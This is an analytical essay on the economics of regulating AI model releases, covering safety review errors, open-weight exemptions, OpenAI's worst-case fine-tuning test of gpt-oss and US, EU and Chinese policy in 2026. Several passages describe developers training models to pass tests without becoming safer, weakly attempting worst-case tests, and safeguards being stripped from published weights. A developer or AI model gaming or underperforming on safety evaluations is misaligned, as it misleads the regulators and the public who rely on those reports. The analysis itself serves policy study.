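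A waiting period can lower quality when something else fixes the release date. If A must release by 0.38 to beat a competitor that the rule exempts, it has to freeze its model ten weeks earlier, and Qi's figure of 0.17 is correct. A firm that has promised investors a launch date would be in the same position.

Actual reviews are shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. It also reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three weeks evaluating it. If the gain of 1 from publishing in the two-firm example accrued evenly over a year, a four-week delay would add less than 0.08 to k, far too little to stop a firm from submitting.

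Waiting can also be useful in itself, which Qi leaves out. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, defenders use a period of restricted access to prepare before attackers get the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless developers also delay development and their own internal use. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public for four months when the post appeared. A real laboratory can use its unreleased model, including to build the next one, but an unreleased system does nothing in Qi's model.

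### When firms are unequal

Qi's main results assume that two firms, A and B, develop equally fast. If B develops at half A's speed, Qi's formula gives A a release time that is too early, because it compares A's payoff from leading with B's payoff from following. That time is about 0.30 years, earlier than against an equally fast rival, supposedly because A races harder. But A would rather wait at that point, since it would earn 0.175 by leading and 0.215 by following.

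B would be willing to lead at about 0.62 years, so A only needs to release just before then. A slower rival gives the leader more time: if B developed at a quarter of A's speed, A could wait until about 0.91 years. The race is worst when the firms are evenly matched, as in the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Open weights may speed up the race if they help the slower firm catch up.

Qi also briefly considers open release. A trailing firm may give up direct revenue to weaken the leader's hold on the market, and Qi claims that this threat makes the leader release sooner. The preprint doesn't derive this claim, and it also finds that a smaller first-mover advantage leads to a later release, which suggests the opposite effect. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly the leader expects its advantage to disappear.

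A single standard also works less well for unequal firms. If B develops at half A's speed, it needs 5.28 years to reach 0.93, so A has the market to itself for 2.64 years after its release. The best standard for B, counting both quality and delay, would be about 0.88. Riordan (1992), in *Regulation and Preemptive Technology Adoption*, found that price and entry rules can usefully slow adoption by making preemption less attractive, and can sometimes change which firm adopts first.

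Qi also concludes that more competitors lead to earlier release, and that a concentrated market is therefore safer. This assumes that the first firm keeps 70% no matter how many rivals it has, while the others share the remaining 30%. Fudenberg and Tirole found that their two-firm result does not extend to larger groups, so Qi's conclusion needs a more careful proof than the preprint gives.

### When nobody knows the right standard

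A standard that is too low can reduce welfare. Suppose the regulator requires a quality of only 0.5, which firms reach after 0.69 years. At that point, releasing together gives each firm a payoff of 0.233, more than the 0.215 it would get by following later, so both release immediately. Welfare is then 0, slightly less than the 0.06 with no rule, because the second firm no longer spends 2.40 years developing its own model, even though the first model is better than it would have been.

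Qi says that any standard between the quality that firms would choose and the social optimum improves welfare, but this relies on the mistaken claim that both firms would otherwise release at a quality of 0.38. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) also warn against weak rules in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's technology.

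A standard that is somewhat too high does less damage in this illustration. If the regulator required 0.99, firms would release after 4.61 years and welfare would be 0.62, close to the best possible 0.71. But the model counts delay as users' only loss and assumes that every firm eventually passes. If a regulator required safeguards that nobody could remove from published weights, open-weight models might never pass, and the standard would in effect ban their release.

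Regulators also need to know what to measure. Qi describes the EU's AI Act as the closest thing to a minimum standard, but notes that European bodies have repeatedly been late in writing the technical details. Qi adds that a vague standard may act like a delay. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think-tank memo calling for mandatory vetting in the United States, describes the American testing body CAISI as understaffed. Long queues there would raise k and make review times hard for firms to predict.

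The most doubtful assumption for open weights is that better models do less harm. Qi measures quality with a single number that combines a model's capability and safety. More development may fix faults, but it may also add capabilities that people can misuse, and anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights. If harm rises with capability, a minimum quality standard could delay harmless models while allowing dangerous ones to be released. The review in the two-firm example avoids this problem because it tests for the hazard directly, although the test is sometimes wrong.

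### Racing when a test could settle the question

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two firms that don't know whether their models are safe. Each can deploy immediately or spend one period testing and then decide whether to deploy. Deployment reveals whether a model is safe, and a firm that deploys a safe model first keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later.

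Suppose the test is perfect, each model has a 0.25 probability of being hazardous, a safe model earns the whole market's profit of 1 per period, and a hazardous one costs its developer 3.2. Deploying at once has an expected first-period payoff of 0.75 × 1 - 0.25 × 3.2 = -0.05, so a single firm would test first. With a rival, going first also brings 70% of the later market instead of half if both models are safe, which has a probability of 0.5625. If second-period income has a weight of 0.9, the larger share adds 0.9 × 0.5625 × 0.2, or about 0.10. This outweighs the 0.05 loss, so both firms deploy without testing.

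If a hazardous model cost its developer 3.6 instead, a firm deploying alone would lose 0.15 in the first period, too much to justify deploying early. When both firms deploy, they share the market and the loss, so each loses only 0.075 and gains 0.10. There are then two equilibria, because each firm deploys early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the bad equilibrium, in which both deploy early, a race driven by fear of missing out. The race also becomes more likely when the models are similar, because both are then more often safe and compete in the later market. If the models were always either both safe or both hazardous, going first would be worth 0.135.

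Making developers pay for harm doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a safe model also brings users a benefit of 4 per period. A single firm then captures a fifth of the total benefit, and Choi and colleagues show that its incentives match society's if it also bears a fifth of the damage, which is 3.2 when the total damage is 16. With that liability, a single firm would test its model first, as society would want, but two competing firms would race to release without testing unless a review were compulsory.

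Poor tests can cause the opposite problem, too little early deployment. If the models are similar and the tests are uninformative, each firm may wait to see what goes wrong when the other deploys. The firms then lose useful information, and users wait longer for models that turn out to be safe. This argument depends on a firm being able to withdraw a hazardous model after the first period. A developer that publishes weights can't do so, and benefits much less from learning by release. With the illustrative figures above, a period of perfect testing is worth users' wait if a hazardous release does more than 15 of damage and the firm can then withdraw it. If the same damage recurs in the second period because the weights remain public, the threshold falls to about 7.9.

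## Errors in the evaluation and how firms respond

A safety review can err by approving a hazardous model (a false pass) or rejecting a safe one (a false fail). In the two-firm example, the review passes 20% of hazardous models and fails 10% of safe ones.

Suppose the government replaced this review with a lottery in which every model passes with probability 0.725, whatever its type. Each firm's model would reach the public as often as before, so each firm's expected payoff would still be 2.35 with a submission cost of 0.2. But the probability that a firm's model is hazardous and reaches the public would be 0.25 × 0.725, or about 0.18. The chance that at least one hazardous model reaches the public would rise from 0.0975 to about 0.33. These figures are illustrative.

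The firms have no reason to prefer the real test to the lottery, so their support for a review says nothing about its accuracy. They care about how often models pass. If each model passes with probability q and both firms submit, each firm earns

4 - 2q - k,

because a pass brings its owner 1 and costs the rival 3. Each firm wants its own model to pass, but together they do better under a stricter review, even one that rejects models at random. An industry that asks for demanding tests may partly be asking for less competition.

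Firms do care about accuracy if they bear some of the damage. A publisher that bears 2 of the 40 units of damage, as in an earlier illustration, would expect to lose 0.36 units from its share under the lottery and 0.10 under the real test.

### When firms know what they are submitting

So far, neither firm has known whether its own model is hazardous. Suppose instead that each firm knows, and that submitting costs 0.25. A firm with a safe model gains 0.9 - 0.25 = 0.65 by submitting. A firm with a hazardous model would lose 0.05 on average, so it keeps the model closed. No hazardous model becomes public, even though the test is no more accurate.

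This selective submission requires a cost between the two pass rates, 0.2 and 0.9. Under the lottery, no cost would separate the firms, since safe and hazardous models have the same chance of passing. Greater accuracy also helps the regulator by widening the gap between the pass rates, and with it the range of fees that separate the firms.

Statisticians have studied this kind of screening. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), a regulator announces its test, and an applicant with private information then decides whether to apply. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) proposes a contract that caps the applicant's reward according to the strength of the evidence, so that ineffective products are not worth submitting. In the two-firm example, a firm with a hazardous model decides not to submit only if publishing is worth less than 0.25/0.2 = 1.25.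 If publishing were worth 2, the firm would submit, so more valuable releases need a higher fee or a stricter test.

A drug regulator can also limit the reward by deciding how widely a company may market its product, as in the example that opens *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026). This does not work for published weights, because anyone can copy them.

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, study how strict a test should be when applicants respond to it. They find that the regulator's errors change predictably on either side of a critical threshold, and they check their model against public data on drug approvals. The two-firm example also has a threshold. At a fee of 0.15, firms submit hazardous models because 20% of them pass. If a stricter test cut that rate to 14%, firms would stop submitting them. The chance that a given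 firm's model is a false pass would then fall from 0.05 to zero, rather than to 0.035 as it would if firms kept submitting. The stricter test would also produce more false fails.

The weak point is how much firms know about whether their own models are hazardous. At a fee of 0.25, a firm submits its model unless it thinks the model is more than about 93% likely to be hazardous, so a developer that is only worried will still apply. It also has little reason to investigate, because knowing for certain would save it 0.05 in the quarter of cases where its model is hazardous, or only 0.0125 on average.

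### Repeated attempts

Now suppose a firm may take the test three times for a single fee of 0.25, and the results are independent. A hazardous model passes at least once with probability 1 - 0.8³ = 0.488. The expected gain exceeds the fee, so firms with hazardous models now submit them, and the chance that at least one hazardous model becomes public rises from zero to about 0.23. If the firm had to pay 0.25 for every attempt, it would lose 0.05 on average each time and would not submit the model.

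The problem comes from counting only the best result. If the reviewer ran the same three tests and required at least two passes, a hazardous model would pass the review with probability 0.104 and a safe one with probability 0.972. Approving a hazardous model and rejecting a safe one would both be less likely than with a single test.

These figures assume that errors are independent from one test to the next. If a hazardous model passes because the test doesn't cover its danger, it will pass every time, and neither a limit on attempts nor a majority rule will help. Developers can also learn from a failure and train the model to do better on the test without making it safer. A developer that can run the official test in private can try several versions of its model and submit one that passes, even if the rules allow only one attempt.

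### Reviewers who decide case by case

If only firms with safe models submit, the reviewer has no reason to reject any of them. But if it approves every model, firms with hazardous models will submit too. To keep submissions selective, the reviewer must commit to keep failing models that it has good reason to think are safe.

Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, study a regulator that makes no such commitment. A firm knows more than the regulator about its product and can run up to two public experiments before it applies. The regulator then approves the product if its expected quality is high enough. A firm that pays a high application cost probably has a good product, so a higher cost leads the regulator to approve more applications, including more bad ones.

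A simplified version without any test shows the mechanism. Suppose a reviewer approves only models that are at least 90% likely to be safe, and publishing is worth 1 to a firm with a safe model and 0.8 to a firm with a hazardous one. In equilibrium, firms submit all safe models and a third of hazardous ones, so exactly 90% of submissions are safe. The reviewer is indifferent between approving and rejecting a submission, and randomly approves just enough of them for a firm with a hazardous model to break even.

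| Illustrative values | Cost of 0.2 | Cost of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of submissions approved | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that a given firm's model is a false pass | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Share of safe models rejected | 75% | 50% |

Doubling the submission cost doubles the false passes. If the test were fixed and firms knew their model's type, a higher cost could only reduce false passes. A government that sets a submission fee therefore needs to know whether its reviewers will keep their standard fixed.

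The cost of experiments has a less consistent effect in Carpenter and Ting's model. When development is short, the regulator wrongly approves more products from firms that can experiment cheaply, which are usually large. When development is long, it wrongly approves more from firms with high costs. Their data on approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration support the prediction that, under particular conditions, larger firms' products lead to fewer mistaken approvals. They did not test their predictions about false fails, because there is little evidence about good drugs that never reach the market.

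In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) ask who should control the standard of evidence. In their model, a company pays for research step by step, with public results, and gains from approval whether or not its product is good. An evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Approval is irreversible, as is the release of open weights.

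If the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops its research as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for the evaluator to approve the model. In the earlier illustration, outsiders gain 12 from a safe release and suffer a net loss of 28 from a hazardous one, so an evaluator acting for them would approve any model at least 70% likely to be safe. A model that starts with a 75% chance of being safe would need no research. If a model starts at 35% and research is free, the company would continue until the evidence either showed that the model was hazardous or raised the probability of safety to 70%. Half of such models would win approval, including every safe one, but 30% of those approved would be hazardous, so outsiders would gain nothing on average.

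An evaluator that commits to a standard in advance avoids both errors if research is free and delay does no harm. When research is expensive or delay matters enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that giving the company control tends to be better for society. A company that pays for research gives up on good products too early, and a demanding evaluator makes this worse. The evaluator also ignores the company's gain from approval, so it asks for too much evidence. Even an evaluator that cares only about its own payoff should promise a more lenient standard than it would apply case by case, because leniency encourages the company to keep researching.

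This argument applies to AI only in part. Henry and Ottaviani count only the payoffs of the company and the evaluator, so the argument requires the evaluator's payoff to include all harm to others. A national agency might ignore harm abroad, where many of the people exposed to a published model live. The case for giving developers control would then be weaker than their analysis implies.

### Testing what a modified model could do

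A review of open weights can also fail because a hazardous model may pass only by refusing dangerous requests, and users can remove the training that makes it refuse. Suppose half of all hazardous models refuse so reliably that they pass as often as safe ones. The pass rate for hazardous models then rises from 0.2 to 0.55, and if both firms submit, the chance that at least one hazardous model becomes public rises from 0.0975 to about 0.26. A review that rewards refusals also gives developers a reason to spend money on them instead of on safety that would survive modification.

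It makes sense to test a closed service's model together with its filters and monitoring, because the developer controls them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds the weights can switch off external filters. It adds that developers can at best make built-in safeguards difficult to remove.

An evaluator of an open-weight model has to estimate what the model could do after someone modifies it. Tse and colleagues argue that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that testers need full access to the weights to get closer to the true limit. They also recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Most users lack the skill to modify a large model, but one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result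 for everyone else.

Better safeguards would make the evaluator's job easier, but the evidence on them is mixed. Casper and colleagues report that removing whole scientific fields from the training data seems to give lasting protection, while removing narrower topics does not. Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences available, but note that a user can supply the missing information through a search tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes technical protections for open-weight models as immature overall.

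### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss for further safety work and ran a worst-case test before publishing it in August 2025. The company's researchers retrained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They compared the altered versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with existing open-weight models.

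Retraining raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of questions, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, so a reviewer who tested only that version would have learned almost nothing about the risk. The retrained version beat the estimated score of human experts on the same questions.

Retraining gpt-oss for hacking made little difference, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. On OpenAI's tests, the altered model did worse than o3 on all but one measure. In outside biology tests, the two scored about the same. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss.

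According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach OpenAI's High level. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help creating known threats.

The comparison with o3 is only mildly reassuring. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored just 1.2 percentage points below o3 on one biology test, where the best models came within five points of the estimated human expert score. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might have got more out of the model with more data or better tools. But they did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. They also share the concern about a "boiling frog" effect over successive releases.

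A developer also has a commercial reason not to try very hard at this kind of test, because it passes by failing to make its own model dangerous. OpenAI says it used its best training methods, but a less careful developer could make a weak attempt and report a similar result. Henry and Ottaviani's model leaves out this problem because it assumes that the company's research is informative and that everyone sees the results. The remedy is probably to have outsiders do the retraining. But if each test cost millions, k might exceed what small developers gain from publishing, and they would then keep safe models closed.

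In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Even a thorough test covers only the methods known at the time. The weights remain available as those methods improve, so a pass that was correct at release can later become false.

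### How an unused release can change a regulator's decision

A release can also affect regulation even if nobody uses the new model. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) consider two parties, Alice and Bob, who each choose an AI model to bargain, trade or persuade for them. A regulator sets the market's rules to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible. The regulator does not test models for safety, so the results apply to safety reviews only by analogy.

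The payoffs come from a downloadable dataset of about 80,000 simulated games among 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. For each set of available models, Shapira and colleagues computed the Nash equilibria under each set of rules and found the rules the regulator would prefer. They then added one model and repeated the calculation, which gave 53,079 comparisons for each type of game and each regulatory goal.

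The next table shows their main example, in which a regulator wants a fair division in a bargaining game.

| Bargaining example from the paper | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After the release, old rules | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| After the release, new rules | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, Alice would adopt the new model and the outcome would become less fair, so the regulator changes the rules to let each side know how much the other loses from delay. Under the new rules, neither side uses the new model, but Alice is better off than before the release and Bob is worse off. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. It accounts for up to about 30% of the cases in which a release helps one party and hurts the other.

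The effect becomes more common when the regulator can ban one model. In bargaining games with a fairness goal, its share rises from 25.0% to 40.6%. The regulator now chooses a ban and a set of rules together, so a new release can change either, and the banned model need not be the new one. The effect becomes rarer again once the regulator can ban enough models.

Shapira and colleagues say their results do not show that the effect has occurred in a real market. They leave out markets with many participants, learning over time, and regulators with incomplete information. They also do not model the decision to release, so they have not shown that a developer would publish a model for this purpose.

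The number of comparisons also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all of them reuse the payoffs of the same 13 models. The regulator in the calculation switches rules for even a tiny improvement, so minor errors in the estimated payoffs could change its choice. A real regulator would probably not change the rules because fairness fell from 1.000 to 0.976.

A similar effect could arise in a safety review that compares each model with those already public. A developer could publish a model that few people want, which would raise the baseline and make its next, more dangerous model seem to add little risk. The paper does not test this. A reviewer could prevent it by using a pre-AI baseline.

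## Rules that cover only some firms or some releases

Suppose the government reviews firm A's model but not firm B's, perhaps because B is based abroad. The illustrative test and the 0.2 payoff deduction for submitting are the same as before. A gains 0.525 by submitting, whatever B does, so it submits. B publishes without a review.

| Illustrative values | No review | Review of A only | Review of both |
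|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected payoff | 2 | 1.525 | 2.35 |
| B's expected payoff | 2 | 2.825 | 2.35 |
| Chance that at least one hazardous model is public | 0.4375 | 0.2875 | 0.0975 |

When the review covers only A, B is certain to publish, so A expects a payoff of 4 + 0.525 - 3 = 1.525. B faces an open competitor only if A's model passes, so it expects 4 + 1 - 0.725 × 3 = 2.825. The chance that at least one firm publishes a hazardous model is 1 - 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.2875. Reviewing one of two equal firms reduces this risk by only 44% as much as reviewing both would.

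Firm A would rather have no review than be the only firm under review, but it does best if the government reviews both firms. It therefore has a commercial reason to ask for wider coverage, even if its managers don't care about safety.

A firm under review would gain 0.475 by escaping it, for example by moving abroad, whether or not its rival is under review. But if both escape, each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 2.35, so the firms face another prisoner's dilemma.

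Governments can end up in the same position. Suppose A and B have different governments, and each government's payoff is its own firm's payoff minus a loss if any hazardous model becomes public. A government's review reduces its firm's payoff by 0.475. If the other government also reviews, the review lowers the chance of a public hazard by 0.19, which is worthwhile if the loss exceeds 2.5. If the other government does not review, it lowers the chance by only 0.15, and the loss must exceed about 3.2. Between those values, each government reviews only if it expects the other to. If the loss is 2.4, neither reviews, although both countries would be better off if both did.

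Partial coverage works much better if it covers the riskier firm. Suppose A's model has a 0.4 chance of being hazardous and B's has a 0.1 chance. Reviewing A alone cuts the chance of a public hazard from 0.46 to about 0.17, which is 80% of the reduction from reviewing both. Reviewing B alone achieves 13% of that reduction. The effectiveness of a rule that exempts some developers therefore depends heavily on how well it separates riskier developers from safer ones.

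### Exempting open releases

An exemption can also depend on how a firm releases its model. Suppose the government requires a review of closed services but not of published weights, and the review reduces a firm's payoff by 0.2 but never blocks a launch. If B holds, A's payoff from holding falls from 4 to 3.8 while its payoff from publishing stays at 5, so its gain from publishing rises by the same 0.2, from 1 to 1.2.

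This could change the decision of a firm that would otherwise narrowly prefer to stay closed. The leader in the earlier three-firm race lost 1 by publishing, so it would publish only if the avoided cost were greater than 1. Nothing changes in the two-firm example, because both firms publish anyway.

The effect is worse if failing the review prevents a closed launch. Suppose failure would cost a firm 3. If the firm knows its model is safe, it expects to fail with probability 0.1, so publishing the weights instead saves it 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If it knows its model is hazardous, it expects to fail with probability 0.8, so publishing saves it 0.2 + 2.4 = 2.6. Suppose either firm would lose 2 by publishing, before counting these savings. Then the firm with the safe model keeps it closed, and the firm with the hazardous model publishes. In this illustration, the only firm that uses the exemption is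 the one whose model the review should catch, unless that firm expects to pay for enough of the damage.

### A model of rules that reward openness

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study how legal exemptions affect a developer's choice of openness. The developer has a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The game runs as follows:

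1. The regulator announces an openness threshold, θ, and a penalty, p, for any model below it.
2. The developer and the specialist bargain over δ, the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model.
3. The developer chooses an openness level, ω, between 0 and 1.
4. The specialist improves the model's performance from α₀ to α₁, which also equals the revenue it earns.

(The symbols are unrelated to those in earlier models.) The penalty represents the cost of legal duties from which sufficiently open models are exempt. The payoffs are

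developer: [εω + δ(1 - ω)]α₁ - α₀ω - cα₁(1 - ω) - p, with p due only if ω < θ

specialist: [1 - δ(1 - ω)]α₁ - (α₁ - α₀)²/ω - cα₁ω.

As the developer opens its model, it gives up its share of revenue and receives a gain in reputation instead, at a rate of ε. It also pays α₀ω to document the model and manage the risks of releasing it. The cost of running the model, set by c, passes gradually to the specialist. In return, the specialist can improve an open model more cheaply. Its best choice is

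α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 - δ(1 - ω) - cω]/2.

If the developer would otherwise stay closed, it has two main options. It can remain almost fully closed and pay the penalty, or open its model just enough to reach the threshold. Proposition 3 in the paper gives the penalty at which the two are equally good:

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ - ε - c)α₁.

With a smaller penalty, the developer stays closed. The paper describes the developers that comply as lying below this "indifference curve". That is consistent if the threshold is on the vertical axis, because a lower point then means a less demanding threshold for the same penalty.

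The direction of the inequality is right, but the formula overstates the penalty needed. The proof uses the same α₁ for both options, even though the specialist improves an open model more than a closed one. Correcting this subtracts (δ - c)(α₁ - α₀) from the formula. In one of the paper's examples, the correction lowers the critical penalty from about 0.195 to about 0.035. The developer in that example does open its model at a penalty of 0.05, as the corrected formula predicts.

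### Three possible outcomes

The effect of a rule depends mostly on how good the model is before anyone adapts it. The table below compares a weak model (α₀ = 0.1, c = 0.05) with a moderately strong one (α₀ = 1, c = 0.01), with ε = 0.1 for both. The last column is calculated from the paper's payoffs, using a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.9. The other columns come from the paper's examples.

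| Illustrative values | Weak model, no rule | Weak model, θ = 0.6, p = 0.05 | Stronger model, no rule | Stronger model, θ = 0.5, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | about 0 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Final performance | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

With the weak model, both companies gain from the rule, and the developer never has to pay the penalty. They cannot reach this outcome on their own because they agree on the developer's share, δ, before the developer decides whether to open its model. Opening the model this far benefits the developer only if δ is above about 0.82, and under the rule the two companies settle on about 0.97. Without a penalty, a developer with that share would earn more by staying closed (0.092) than by opening (0.058). The specialist would then get only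 0.003, so it would refuse the deal. A penalty of 0.05 reduces the developer's payoff from staying closed to 0.042, which makes opening the better choice, so the specialist can accept the deal.

With the stronger model, the rule takes revenue from the developer and helps the specialist. Qiu and colleagues call this a transfer that encourages innovation, and the specialist improves the model more. But the developer loses 0.38 and the specialist gains less than 0.04, so their joint payoff falls by about a third. Most of the loss is the cost of preparing the model for release.

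In the remaining outcome, the rule causes a loss without increasing openness. Suppose α₀ is 5, c is 0.01 and ε is 0.15. Reaching a threshold of 0.6 would then cost the developer more than it could earn, however the two companies split the revenue. The developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, or withdraws the model if the penalty is too high. Qiu and colleagues therefore advise regulators to match penalties to a model's performance and not to spend money enforcing thresholds that developers will ignore.

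This advice depends on the assumed cost of release, α₀ω. At full openness, that cost equals all the revenue the unadapted model could earn, which seems far too high for publishing weights. If the cost were a tenth as large and the companies split the revenue equally, a penalty above about 1.25 would make even the developer of the strongest model comply.

Qiu and colleagues support the model with release data showing that better-performing models tend to be more closed. The data are not entirely reliable, because they list Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 as closed, although both companies published the weights of these models.

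The model concerns rules that promote openness rather than safety. It includes no hazard and no rival developer, and it treats the penalty as pure waste. If p were instead the cost of a safety review, a developer that stayed closed and paid it would be funding the protection that the review was meant to provide, and the outcome that the paper treats as a loss could be the best one for the public.

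### Regulating the specialist instead of the developer

A government might exempt the developer of an open-weight model and regulate the companies that build products with it. Laufer and colleagues show how this can make products less safe. In the simplest version of their model, a developer first brings a product to a safety level β₀, and a specialist then raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

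The table shows the case where revenue equals β₁, the companies split it equally, and adding an amount x of safety costs either company x²/2.

| Illustrative values | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.425 |
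| Developer must reach 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

When the rule binds only the specialist, the developer can skip safety work and rely on the specialist to reach the 0.8 minimum alone. The product becomes less safe than with no rule, and the specialist loses most of its profit. Any minimum between 0.75 and 1 has this effect in the illustration.

A suitable rule for both companies makes the product safer and increases both payoffs. Without a rule, each company does too little safety work because the other receives half of the resulting revenue. Binding minimums work like an enforceable agreement to do more. In the paper's main numerical example, with three specialists, regulating only the specialists reduces safety for two of them, while regulating everyone avoids this.

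The backfiring effect occurs only if the developer would have invested in safety without regulation. In this model, a laboratory that publishes its weights and earns nothing from the resulting products has no incentive to invest in safety, so a rule for specialists cannot make it invest less. Someone who downloads the weights to cause harm also won't comply with a product rule as a specialist would. The model therefore fits ordinary faults in commercial products better than deliberate misuse.

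### The European exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some disclosure and documentation duties. According to Qiu and colleagues, a developer that earns money from the model cannot use the exemption. This could exclude companies that publish a model's weights and also sell access to it.

Developers that qualify for the exemption don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether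 or not they publish the weights.

The EU has therefore chosen something close to a review of the riskier firm only. How well this works depends on how closely computing power tracks danger. A developer can distil a large model's abilities into a smaller one, and a narrow model trained for biology may be hazardous well below the EU's compute threshold. The threshold still covers large open models that a blanket exemption would leave out. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch estimates of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Chinese training runs, which is above the EU threshold.

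### The American framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the order as a shift from his earlier hands-off approach. On 4 August, officials told leading AI companies that the tests would exclude open-weight models.

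According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and it doesn't clearly define either condition. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, adds that Chinese open-weight models are exempt too.

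The framework does place some burdens on developers of closed models. During the review period, they are to limit their own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. If the payoff of 4 from a closed model in the two-firm example accrued evenly over a year, a 30-day delay to the launch would alone reduce that payoff by about 0.33. A company could avoid most of this loss by testing the model while preparing the launch.

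The tests are voluntary, so a closed developer can in principle avoid the whole burden by declining. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, says some in the industry consider it risky to bypass the government. The practical value of the open-weight exemption depends on how much pressure closed developers feel to take part.

The exemption could still change. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models, and Xinhua mentions a possible review if such models make a leap in capability. The government still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check its terms. However, a White House official told Reuters on 24 November that the administration's policy on open-weight models was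 one of "strong support" (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*).

A separate White House accord applies to specific companies rather than types of release. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, so the accord could cover some open releases that the testing framework leaves out. Amazon, which published Ergo in December, is not a signatory.

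### China's draft export controls

China has considered restricting its AI models through export control. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) carried a Reuters report that officials had discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to the report, as quoted in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, the talks covered both closed and more open models, and any limits might apply only to future models.

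Xi's speech in Shanghai later that month supported open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* He argues that the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

On 16 October, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a draft joint announcement by the commerce and science ministries, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

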